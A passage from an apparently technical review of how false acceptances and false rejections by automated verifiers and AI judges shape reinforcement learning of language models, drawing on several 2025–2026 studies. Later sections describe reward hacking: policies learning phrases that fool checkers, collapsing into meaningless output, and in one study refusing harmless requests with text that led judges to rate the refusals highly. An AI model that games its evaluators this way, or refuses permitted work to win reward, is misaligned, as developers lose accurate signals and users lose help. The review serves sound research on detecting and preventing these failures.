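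The same theory does explain the result at low base rates. The speed of learning depends on $J/\sigma$, and the two judges have the same $J$ but different $\sigma$. At a base rate of 12.8%, the judge with only false rejections passes about 4% of programs, which gives a $J/\sigma$ of 1.56. The other passes 74%, which gives 0.68. With groups of only eight, and assuming every problem is equally hard, the gaps are 0.75 for the first judge and 0.60 for the second. The judge with false rejections still has the larger gap, even though about 73% of its groups contain no signal, compared with 9% for the other.

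Swapping a judge's two error rates gives it the same σ at a base rate of 20% that it had at 80%, and likewise for any two base rates that add up to 100%. In large groups with random errors, training is therefore faster with the judge that makes more false rejections while fewer than half of the outputs are correct, and with the judge that makes more false acceptances once more than half are. The coding policies' share of correct outputs stayed far below half throughout.

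### A grid of error rates on school maths

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, concludes instead that false rejections do more damage, and that reducing them would help more than additional computing power. The experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Both error rates varied from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 points, with 8, 16 or 32 outputs sampled per problem. Each model had one run in each of the 108 resulting settings.

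To summarise the runs, Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a model's final accuracy. Writing $x$ for the false acceptance rate, $p$ for the false rejection rate and $r$ for the number of outputs per problem, the equation for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.508 + 0.565x + 0.577p - 0.936x^2 - 1.052p^2 - 1.978xp + 0.0344\log_2 r$$

The coefficients for the two errors are almost the same, and the three squared and product terms are close to $-(x+p)^2$. The predicted accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the sum of the error rates, which is $1-J$. The equation suggests that a developer could predict this model's results almost entirely from $J$, and it doesn't show a strong asymmetry between the two errors.

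The next table uses the equations for both models to compare settings in which the false acceptance and false rejection rates are swapped, with 16 outputs per problem.

| False acceptance / false rejection | 1.5B model | 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.6% | 46.4% |
| 30% / 0% | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| 0% / 30% | 72.4% | 44.3% |
| 50% / 0% | 69.4% | 32.3% |
| 0% / 50% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| 50% / 20% | 57.0% | 22.9% |
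| 20% / 50% | 54.9% | 24.1% |

At the same error rates, false rejections reduced the larger model's performance by 0.7 to 2.3 points more than false acceptances did, while false acceptances reduced the smaller model's performance by 1.3 to 4.4 points more than false rejections did. Mitsuhashi and colleagues describe the trend as similar for both models, but the equation for the smaller model doesn't support the claim that false rejections are worse.

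Oddly, the table also suggests that, for the larger model, rewards with 30% false acceptances and no false rejections beat perfect rewards by more than 8 points. Mitsuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that moderate false acceptance helps and that false rejections always hurt. But the same equation predicts a gain of nearly 8 points from 30% false rejections and no false acceptances.

The equation's quadratic form probably created both gains. If accuracy is nearly flat at low error rates and then drops steeply as J approaches zero, a quadratic curve fitted to it will bulge upwards in between. Mitsuhashi and colleagues urge caution about this optimum because they ran each setting only once.

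They suggest that false acceptances act as a regulariser, a disturbance that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, and cite *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* in support. The first version of that paper proposed regularisation, but for false acceptances and false rejections occurring equally. In the revised version, Plesner and colleagues call the idea untested.

Under the midpoint rule, false rejections should do more harm than false acceptances to a policy that spends most of its training above 50%, and less harm to one that stays below it. With clean rewards and 16 outputs per problem, the larger model finished at about 65% and the smaller one at about 46%. The fitted differences for both models are in the direction the rule predicts, and the coding experiment also fits the rule. This could be luck, since the differences are small and come from single runs. A real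 batch also mixes problems from both sides of the midpoint.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also tested whether sampling more outputs can make up for bad verdicts, as "rate, not fate" might suggest. Each doubling of outputs per problem added about 3 points for the larger model and 6 for the smaller one, but a gap remained between noisy and accurate rewards. They conclude that computing power can't replace an accurate verifier.

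The results in their appendix are more mixed. With both error rates at 30%, the larger model did better with 64 outputs per problem than it did with clean rewards and only 4. The same was true of the smaller model even with both rates at 40%. More sampling can therefore recover some of the loss, although a developer with a better judge would benefit from the extra samples too. Each run made only one pass through the data, so the results don't show whether the remaining gap would persist with longer training.

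### Why another grid cannot settle the question

The first version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, from April 2026, advised developers to "prioritize moderate accuracy with high precision over perfect verification". Its experiments with injected errors used equal rates of false acceptance and false rejection, so they couldn't show that precision matters more than recall. The advice rested on the two runs with real judges, where the 4B judge had higher recall but lower precision and trained the worse policy.

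The revised version adds a grid of 25 combinations of false acceptance and false rejection rates, each run once. It no longer recommends precision over recall, because Plesner and colleagues realised that the grid can't separate the effects of the two errors.

The problem lies in how they injected the errors. For each group of outputs, the software made two random decisions. With a probability equal to the false rejection rate $a$, it turned every pass in the group into a fail. With a probability equal to the false acceptance rate $b$, it turned every fail into a pass. There are three possible results:

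- If neither decision triggers, the advantages are correct. This has probability $(1-a)(1-b)$.
- If both trigger, every verdict is reversed and every advantage changes sign. This has probability $ab$.
- If only one triggers, all outputs receive the same reward and the group provides no signal. This has probability $a+b-2ab$.

In a group with two correct outputs and six incorrect ones, all eight fail if the judge wrongly rejects both correct outputs and makes no other errors. All eight pass if its only errors are accepting the six incorrect ones. The policy receives no update in either case, so the two kinds of error have the same effect on it.

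With 30% false rejections and 10% false acceptances, 63% of groups keep the right advantages, 3% have them reversed and 34% lose their signal. The percentages are the same with 10% false rejections and 30% false acceptances, so any difference between the two runs is due to chance.

The rewards in this experiment also included a small penalty, unaffected by the errors, for failing to produce a block of code. Plesner and colleagues calculate that this penalty, which might have broken the symmetry, changes the advantages by at most about one part in 78,000.

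Their analysis also shows that two judges with identical error rates can produce different training signals. For example, both judges might have false acceptance and false rejection rates of 10%. If the two types of error always occur together and reverse whole groups, 90% of groups are right and 10% are reversed. If they occur independently, 81% are right, 1% are reversed and 18% carry no signal. The average advantage is 80% of its error-free value in both cases, but the second judge rarely pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

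Rad and colleagues and Mitsuhashi and colleagues flipped each output's verdict independently, so their experiments don't have this symmetry and can compare the errors.

### Equal rates or equal numbers of mistakes

Whether false acceptances are more harmful than false rejections also depends on what the comparison holds equal. The next table shows four judges marking 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are correct. A perfect judge would have a $J/\sigma$ of 3.33.

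| Judge | Wrong verdicts | J | J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% false acceptances only | 180 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| 20% false rejections only | 20 | 0.80 | 2.95 |
| 5.6% false acceptances only | 50 | 0.94 | 2.64 |
| 50% false rejections only | 50 | 0.50 | 2.29 |

The first two judges have equal error rates and so equal J, but the one that makes false acceptances gives a much smaller gap because its 20% applies to 900 incorrect outputs instead of 100 correct ones. The last two judges make the same number of mistakes and so have equal accuracy, but the one that makes false rejections gives the smaller gap. Without the division by σ, it would train the policy only about half as fast as the other.

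On hard prompts, raising the false acceptance rate by one percentage point does more harm than raising the false rejection rate by the same amount, but a single false acceptance does less harm than a single false rejection. Both comparisons reverse at a base rate of 90%.

This resolves much of the apparent conflict between the two findings. Rad and colleagues held J equal at a low base rate, where false acceptances should look worse. Xu and colleagues recovered individual correct answers to hard problems, where each false rejection does the most harm.

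A developer choosing a threshold needs to know how much each false acceptance and each false rejection harms training, because moving the threshold changes the verdicts on a particular set of outputs. Comparing two judges by their published error rates also requires the base rate of correct outputs, because the number of mistakes of each kind that the policy receives depends on both.

### When real judges train the policies

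Comparisons of real judges have conflicting results. Results with the 4B judge suggest that low precision is harmful. But when El Mansouri and colleagues compared two reward models, the stricter one produced the worse policies. In both cases, the judges differed in overall quality as well as in their balance of false acceptances and false rejections.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They tested 52 language models as judges and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial questions. The judges marked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the verdicts. Three costlier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as reference judges. The team measured each judge's agreement with these references on a fixed set of responses, and later used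 the references to score the trained policies.

A judge's agreement with the reference judges helped predict how well the policy it trained would score, but it didn't rank the judges correctly. On the medical questions, GPT-oss-20B had a higher F1 score than Grok 4.20, yet the 8-billion-parameter policy it trained scored 0.37, while the one Grok trained scored 0.46. The inexpensive Gemma 4 26B trained a policy that scored 0.45.

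On the harder medical questions, the results with the same policy size were just as uneven:

| Judge | F1 against the reference judges | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | about 0.76 | Below the untrained model |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | Low, but above the untrained model |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges about equally often, but training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen made the policy worse. Qwen3 8B was judging a copy of itself, which may have contributed, although the paper doesn't establish why the policy collapsed. Very low agreement was still a warning sign. LFM2 24B had very low agreement, and a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with it also fell well below its starting point.

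Across all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average only one point below the best policy, and grading cost 98.8% less than it would have with the reference judges. But Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues chose this judge after seeing the training results, so a developer couldn't have identified it from agreement alone. They also didn't train any policy with a reference judge.

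The study didn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, and criterion-by-criterion rewards make this harder to do. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. A judge that wrongly marks a fault as present lowers the reward, so a false acceptance of the criterion acts like a false rejection of the whole response.

Errors that the judge repeats across a whole group can also cancel out. Suppose a criterion is worth 0.2 and the judge wrongly rejects it for all eight responses to a question. Every reward and the group mean fall by 0.2, so the advantages don't change. These eight false rejections lower the judge's F1 but don't affect the policy. If the judge makes the same mistake on only four of the responses, it changes their ranking and the policy learns from the error.

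The revised *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* recommends that developers examine how a judge's scores differ among outputs for the same prompt, as well as its overall error rates. A developer could sample several outputs for each of a few hundred prompts, score them with both the judge and a reference check, and compare the advantages computed from each set of scores. Unlike precision or recall, this comparison measures how the judge's errors change the advantages used to train the policy.

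## False acceptances that the policy learns to produce

If a feature such as tone or layout makes the judge pass incorrect outputs, the policy can learn to produce that feature. A false acceptance rate that was low before training can then rise to nearly 100%.

### What makes a false acceptance exploitable

Gupta and Joshi call a false acceptance exploitable when the policy can produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it. The feature has to occur in some of the policy's early outputs, because training can only reinforce what the policy samples. Outputs with the feature also have to pass more often than the policy's other outputs.

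The second condition follows from the group-normalised advantage. Suppose that a share $f$ of the outputs to a prompt contain the feature and pass with probability $m$, while the rest pass with probability $n$. The mean reward is $q = fm + (1-f)n$, so outputs with the feature have an average advantage of

$$\frac{m-q}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-f)(m-n)}{\sigma}$$

This is positive whenever $m$ exceeds $n$. As the policy improves, $n$ rises because more outputs without the feature are correct. If the judge makes no other errors, a feature that gets outputs passed half the time raises the expected reward when 20% of the other outputs are correct, but lowers it when 80% are.

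How often the feature must occur depends on the length of the run. With 256 outputs per update, a feature found in one output in 1,000 appears about once every four updates. A feature found in one output in a million would probably never appear in 500 updates.

The earlier example of a phrase that often gets incorrect outputs past the lenient judge meets both conditions. The phrase appears in 5% of incorrect outputs, and those outputs pass 95% of the time. Other incorrect outputs pass 16% of the time, and correct ones pass 90% of the time. The table shows how a simplified policy changes over time, in arbitrary units. It assumes that 20% of outputs are correct at the start, and that the share of each kind of output grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its pass rate and the average.

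| Time | Correct | Incorrect with the phrase | Pass rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 34% | 20% |
| 5 | 74% | 19% | 86% | 74% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| 20 | 65% | 35% | 92% | 95% |
| 40 | 40% | 60% | 93% | 95% |

Most of the rise in the false acceptance rate happens while the policy is still improving. Training removes incorrect outputs that fail, so most of the remaining incorrect outputs are ones that pass. Accuracy peaks at about 77% and then falls, because the phrase earns slightly more reward than a correct answer. The reward rises throughout training.

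### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues studied this process with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They added chosen errors to that checker and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 updates with DAPO. Each update used four answers to each of 64 problems. The table gives the share of new problems that each policy solved in one attempt.

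| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects every answer in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a harmless word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
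| Accepts any answer containing a harmful word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed training, as theory predicts. But when half of its correct answers were rejected, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 updates. Systematic false rejections also caused delays: the policy first stopped using the format that the checker rejected, then learned almost as usual.

The policies still learned under an extreme version of this error, in which the checker rejected every answer in English and so failed nearly all correct answers at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misidentified. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can't work around a checker that rejects every answer to a whole class of problems, because no output on those problems earns a reward.

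With the 10% tolerance, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about the 50th update. Almost every answer then passed, so most groups provided no training signal and accuracy levelled off, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The approximate answers did no further damage, because learning to get close to the true value doesn't conflict with learning to reach it.

Both words guaranteed a pass, but they had very different effects. With each word, the policy learned a whole way of answering. The harmless word usually introduced a normal worked solution, and the policy kept its reasoning mostly intact. With the harmful word, the policy wrote program code that it couldn't run, so it made up the result.

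The Qwen policy trained with the harmless word kept its ability to solve problems. Given 16 attempts per problem, it solved 90.0% of them, almost the same as the 91.0% after training with a perfect checker. The policy trained with the harmful word lost most of its ability, solving 4.0% with 16 attempts, compared with 86.2% before training.

The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse also appeared in three repeated runs, with two other training algorithms and in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, a small instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the harmful word during training, and it learned as if the checker were perfect. The damage from a checker's flaw can therefore depend on which policy is being trained.

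### Why some features cause collapse

To explain the difference between the words, Egashira and colleagues measured how each feature relates to being correct. Let $A_i^*$ be the advantage that output $i$ would get from a perfect judge, and $S$ the set of outputs that contain the feature. The feature's conditional advantage is

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^*$$

A perfect judge would reward a feature if outputs with it tend to be better than the average answer to the same problem. An imperfect judge can strongly reward a feature even if a perfect judge would penalise the outputs that contain it.

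They then chose about 60 three-word phrases and trained OLMo once for each, with a checker that passed any answer containing that phrase. The four runs below show how the result depended on both frequency and conditional advantage.

| Share of early outputs with the phrase | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
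| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The initial false acceptance rates were close to the frequencies in the first column, because every answer with the phrase passed. A rate of about 13% was enough to cause total collapse in the first run, whereas a random false acceptance rate of 50% had lowered OLMo's score by only six points. The second phrase was just as harmful but only half as common, and it gradually disappeared during training. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage caused plateaus even when they were rare, because they became more common along with the correct answers that contained them.

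An example by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, suggests why the rarer harmful phrase could fade even though it always earned a pass. Imagine a policy that can give only three answers: a correct one, an incorrect one that passes and one that fails. Write $p_G$ and $p_H$ for the probabilities of the correct answer and the false pass. Under an idealised update without group normalisation, the log-odds of the false pass against the correct answer change at the rate

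$$(1 - p_G - p_H)(p_H - p_G)$$

A false pass and a correct answer earn the same reward, but the more common one gets more reinforcement, so its lead grows. If the false pass starts at 5% and the correct answer at 15%, the policy comes to favor the correct answer. It favors the false pass if the starting figures are reversed. Moya and colleagues point out that this result depends on how this simple policy represents its choices, and that a neural network may not behave the same way.

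### A lower error rate with a worse result

In one case in the arithmetic experiments, removing false acceptances made training worse. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value and halved its range, so that it accepted incorrect answers only above the true value or only below it.

The new checker accepted strictly fewer incorrect answers, so its initial false acceptance rate was lower. The rate still rose to nearly 1 during training, and the policies, especially OLMo, ended up less accurate than those trained with the full range. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the policies learned to overestimate or underestimate because the range was one-sided.

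Suppose the true value is 80 and the checker accepts answers within 10% of it, from 72 to 88. A policy that makes small arithmetic errors is safest aiming at the middle of the range, which is 80. If the checker instead accepts only 80 to 88, the safest target is 84, so the policy earns the most reward by aiming at a wrong answer.

Some features are also harder for the policy to control than others. When the checker accepted incorrect answers of a certain length, the false acceptance rate usually stayed below 30% and training only slowed. When the range of accepted lengths was wider, the policy could hit it more easily, and the rate rose to about 50%.

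Egashira and colleagues planted all of these errors, but policies also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with an AI judge in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the same meaningless fragment. With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, so whether a policy finds a weakness can depend on chance. In a third experiment, researchers gave judges eight biases. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 updates and never exploited the other two.

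### Leaky code tests that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by Chuyifei Zhang, provides the main evidence that persistent false acceptances can be nearly harmless. Zhang chose the main analysis before running the experiment. A 1.5-billion-parameter coding model was trained on 250 short Python tasks and rewarded for passing either each task's original tests (about three on average) or a separate set of about 105. Zhang ran each version five times, with 400 updates per run, then scored all the policies on tasks they hadn't trained on, using the larger type of test set.

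If the original tests accept a wrong program once, they accept it every time, so their errors are not random. Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with these tests, but on new tasks the policies trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower, as noted earlier. The upper confidence limit for this gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

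The policies had improved by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on new tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of that gain. The result rules out a collapse but not a moderate slowdown.

Some of the supposed false acceptances resulted from errors in the larger test sets. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a check of all 2,821 programs from this model that passed the original tests but failed the larger sets. About 48% were wrong. The others included correct programs that a faulty extra test had rejected.

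The policy doesn't seem to have learned to produce the wrong programs during training. Zhang sampled programs from three models before training and kept only those that passed the original tests. The typical wrong outputs already appeared among them, and 9 of 11 recurring errors were at least as common as after training. In longer runs of 800 updates with two other models, the share of reward going to false acceptances showed no growth, although the test was too weak to rule out a modest rise in one model.

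In the arithmetic experiments, a single word or phrase earned a pass on every problem. The main difference here is probably that each false acceptance worked on only one task, so a policy that learns to write one of these wrong programs gains nothing on the next task. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

An AI judge might miss a particular bug in one program, and it might also accept any program too readily when a confident explanation comes with it. The policy can learn to exploit the second weakness much more easily, because every prompt gives it another chance to do so. A developer who checks false acceptances should therefore count them and also look for features they share across prompts.

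### What verdicts alone can reveal

The judge's verdicts show how often outputs pass, but the number of correct outputs can fall while the pass rate rises. Moya and colleagues work out when this happens for a judge that accepts every correct output. If $p$ is the pass rate and $h$ is the share of passes that are wrong, then $p(1-h)$ of all outputs are correct. Writing a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls when

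$$p\,\dot h > (1-h)\,\dot p$$

For example, if the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of passes that are wrong grows from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up, but correct passes fall from 45% to 42% of all outputs.

They also identify two forces that determine whether the wrong share grows. The first is an overlap between what the policy learns from correct outputs and what produces false passes. A change that favours correct outputs over failures may favour false passes even more, though this force can also work in the opposite direction. The second force always favours false passes and, other things being equal, gets stronger as they make up more of the passes.

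In simulations with a simple policy, the outcome depended on how many of the initial passes were wrong. When 10% were wrong, both reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. These figures are specific to the simulation, but they give a reason to worry about low precision early in training if the policy can learn to produce the errors.

A developer can't reliably detect false acceptances from the training record alone. If two runs have the same judge, prompts, policy, random choices and verdicts, their rewards, updates and logs will be identical, even if every output that passes is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. Any alarm based on those records would go off in both runs or in neither.

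By the same argument, an automatic correction that uses only the training record can't be guaranteed to reduce false passes without also reducing correct outputs. Whichever group of passing outputs it makes less likely, there could be a task on which that group is correct and the others are wrong.

These proofs concern guarantees that must hold for every definition of correctness that fits the verdicts. A developer who knows the task can rule out many of these definitions, for example by recognising that an output is nonsense. The warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues propose may also work in practice without labels, but it can't be guaranteed to work for every task.

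Moya and colleagues tested a correction that uses extra labels. They trained a small language model to replace digits according to a set of rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a misleading hint that made a false pass easy to produce. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of outputs passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

They then audited some of the passes for correctness and adjusted each update to make the wrong ones less likely. They left out any part of the adjustment that would change how fast the overall pass rate grew, so probability moved from false passes to correct outputs. At the end, 97.2% of outputs were correct when every pass was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter were. The audits were error-free and the task had one obvious shortcut, conditions easier than most developers face.

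Egashira and colleagues used trusted labels more simply, replacing the faulty checker with the exact one for some updates. Using the exact checker once every ten updates was mostly enough to turn a plateau into a delay. They had to use it every second update to prevent the collapse caused by the harmful word. In most cases the policy kept producing the feature but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. All its answers then passed the faulty checker, so the policy learned only from the updates that used the exact one.

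### When the reference judge is fooled too

These corrections depend on a check that the policy hasn't learned to fool. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested using another AI judge as that check. They used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores for answers to general requests. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for three policies, and the reference judge scored the policies' answers.

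Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows how closely they agreed with the reference judge before policy training (100 is perfect agreement) and how the reference judge scored the policies trained with them.

| Judge used for the reward | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
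| 14B, no reasoning, given detailed criteria | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement | 86.0 | Fell late in training |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement didn't predict which policies would keep improving. Non-reasoning judges of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, eventually rewarded outputs that the reference judge rated poorly. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the original model.

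The rising scores in the last two rows misleadingly suggest that reasoning judges succeeded. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused harmless requests and added text that led the judge to treat the refusals as correct. The reference judge gave these refusals high scores, and rewriting its instructions several times did not stop this.

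The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this 8-billion-parameter policy's answers over a baseline model's 89.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Policies that started from the two Qwen models didn't do as well.

Training on the reference judge's reasoning may have given the smaller judges some of the same weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool a smaller judge could also fool the reference judge. Whatever the cause, a developer relying on either the reference judge or the benchmark would have concluded that training was going well. People had to read the outputs to find out what the policy had learned.

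### What a stricter threshold can change

A stricter threshold can stop exploitation if it makes outputs with the feature pass less often. Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of a lower pass rate by making the harmful word trigger a pass only some of the time. When it did so 50% of the time, the policies no longer exploited it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. At 80%, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about 100 updates, and ended below the level reached with a perfect checker.

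The two conditions for exploitability help explain these results. With a pass rate of 50%, omitting the harmful word earns more reward than using it once more than half of the answers without it are correct. With 80%, the policy has to become much more accurate before omitting the word earns more, and rewards for the word make it harder to reach that accuracy.

A stricter threshold also fails more correct outputs, which can make exploitation worse. The strict judge's 2% false acceptance rate could come almost entirely from a feature that appears in 2% of incorrect outputs, if outputs with that feature pass 95% of the time. If they also pass 95% of the time at the lenient threshold, where 90% of correct outputs pass, their advantage over correct outputs is 5 percentage points. At the strict threshold, only 70% of correct outputs pass, so the advantage grows to 25 points. In the simplified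 model used earlier, outputs with the feature would gain on correct outputs five times as fast at the strict threshold.

The overall false acceptance rate can fall by a factor of ten while the policy gains more from the most damaging false acceptances. At each threshold, a developer therefore needs to compare recall with the pass rate of outputs that have the exploited feature.

Tightening a tolerance may also do little because the policy can adapt. When Egashira and colleagues reduced the tolerance for approximate answers from 100% of the true value to 10%, final accuracy rose by only 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.5 for OLMo. For an instruction-tuned model that was already good at getting close to the true value, accuracy plateaued even at a tolerance of 0.01% and declined at every larger tolerance they tried.

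No threshold can help if the exploiting outputs already get the highest scores. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received 9 out of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Any threshold that passed the best correct answers would have passed these outputs too.

Liu and colleagues rewarded the score itself, so the policies had a reason to keep raising it to the maximum of 9. With a pass mark of 7, a policy might have stopped at 7, and raising the mark to 8 would then have rejected its outputs for a while. But these policies could learn to reach 9, as the experiment shows, so a higher mark might only have delayed the problem. To remove the incentive, the developer would have to change how the judge scores those outputs.

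## Penalising false acceptance when training the judge

If a policy has learned to write incorrect outputs that earn the judge's top score, the developer has to change the judge. One option is to train it with a heavier penalty for accepting an incorrect output than for rejecting a correct one. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges for agents that operate computers and found that most erred towards acceptance. Accepting an unfinished task as a success was every judge's most common mistake and made up two-thirds of all errors.

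For a judge with a calibrated score, however, a heavier penalty in training has the same effect as a higher threshold afterwards.

### What the weight does to the scores

Judges that output a score usually learn from labelled outputs by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the score moves away from the label. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained a judge of maths answers this way, with equal weight on both kinds of output. To penalise false acceptance, a developer multiplies the loss on incorrect outputs by a weight $w$. With $y = 1$ for a correct output, $y = 0$ for an incorrect one and $s$ for the judge's score, the loss is

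$$L = -\,y\log s \;-\; w\,(1-y)\log(1-s)$$

The effect on an ideal judge follows in three steps:

1. Take all the outputs that look alike to the judge, a share $p$ of them correct. Giving them all the score $s$ costs $-p\log s - w(1-p)\log(1-s)$ on average.
2. This cost is lowest when $\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{1}{w}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives $s = \frac{p}{p+w(1-p)}$.
3. The score therefore reaches 0.5 when $p = w(1-p)$, or

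$$p = \frac{w}{1+w}$$

With $w = 4$ and a threshold of 0.5, the judge passes an output only if the output has at least an 80% chance of being correct. An unweighted, calibrated judge with a threshold of 0.8 would pass the same outputs. The cost rule also gives a threshold of 0.8 for a cost ratio of 4.

The weight divides the odds of every output by the same number, so it changes neither the order of the outputs nor the ROC curve. Outputs with a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of being correct get scores of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.83. A larger weight could move the imaginary judge from its lenient operating point to its strict one, but it couldn't combine the 90% recall of the lenient point with the 2% false acceptance rate of the strict one.

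The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, gives a general formula for converting between weights and thresholds and credits the proof to Elkan. A developer should either weight the training or raise the threshold, not both. Training with $w = 4$ and setting the threshold at 0.8 would pass only outputs whose odds of being correct are at least 16 to 1, or a 94% chance.

The mix of training examples also acts as a weight. Counting each incorrect output four times in a balanced data set is like training on data in which only 20% of outputs are correct. The resulting scores are calibrated for a policy that is right 20% of the time. For that policy, a threshold of 0.5 treats false acceptance and false rejection as equally bad. To enforce a cost ratio of 4 as well, each incorrect output would need a total weight of 16.

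### When a weight and a threshold differ

The derivation assumes that the judge can learn the true probability for every output. In practice those probabilities are unknown, as *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* points out, so shifting the threshold is only a heuristic.

A small judge may not have the capacity to learn every useful pattern, and giving false acceptances extra weight can change which ones it learns. Suppose a judge has room for only one of two checks. The first accepts 95% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, and the second accepts 60% and 2%. With 1,000 outputs, half of them correct, the first check makes 175 errors and the second 210, so unweighted training favours the first. If each false acceptance counts four times, the totals become 625 and 240, and weighted training favours the second. Using cross-entropy instead of error counts gives the same result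 in each case. A developer who trained without the weight couldn't recover the second check by moving the threshold, because the judge never learned it.

When training data is scarce, it can be better to train the judge without weights and apply a strict threshold to its scores. A strict threshold depends on accurate scores for outputs that are probably correct, and few of the incorrect examples in a training set look that good. If the judge can represent the true probabilities, unweighted training generally uses those examples more efficiently. Weighted training relies more heavily on a few incorrect outputs, and each mislabelled one counts $w$ times.

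Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that weighting errors during training can give worse results even when the results are measured by weighted loss. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, treating a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. One version used that weight in training, while the other trained without it and adjusted the predictions afterwards. The unweighted version had the lower weighted loss after every pass through the data, in all five runs. Unweighted training also did better on the CIFAR image benchmark.

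Their explanation is that a loss function affects both how a model classifies what it has learned and how much it gains by learning more. Weighting the loss corrects the classification but can reduce the gain from learning more. Suppose a judge learns to split a group of similar outputs into slightly better and slightly worse ones. The table shows how much this reduces the weighted loss relative to how much it reduces the unweighted loss, when both losses give a balanced data set the same total weight.

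| Share of the group that is correct | $w = 4$ | $w = 99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 1.39 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 1.55 | 1.00 |

The ratio is exactly 1 at the threshold that the weight implies, which is 80% for a weight of 4 and 99% for a weight of 99. The judge gains less from learning below that threshold and more above it. A weight of 4 mostly shifts learning towards outputs that are likely to pass, which may be what the developer wants. A weight of 99 removes nearly all the gain from telling uncertain outputs apart, and early in training almost all outputs are uncertain. The X-ray result is therefore a stronger reason to avoid extreme weights than moderate ones.

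In a large network, the weight may also stop having any effect. If the network can fit every training label with near certainty, then $p$ is effectively 0 or 1 for each example, and the formula gives the same scores whatever the weight. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) observed this in image and text models. The weights changed the models' decisions early in training, but after many passes through the data, models trained with very different weights behaved alike. Removing some examples of one class had a lasting effect.

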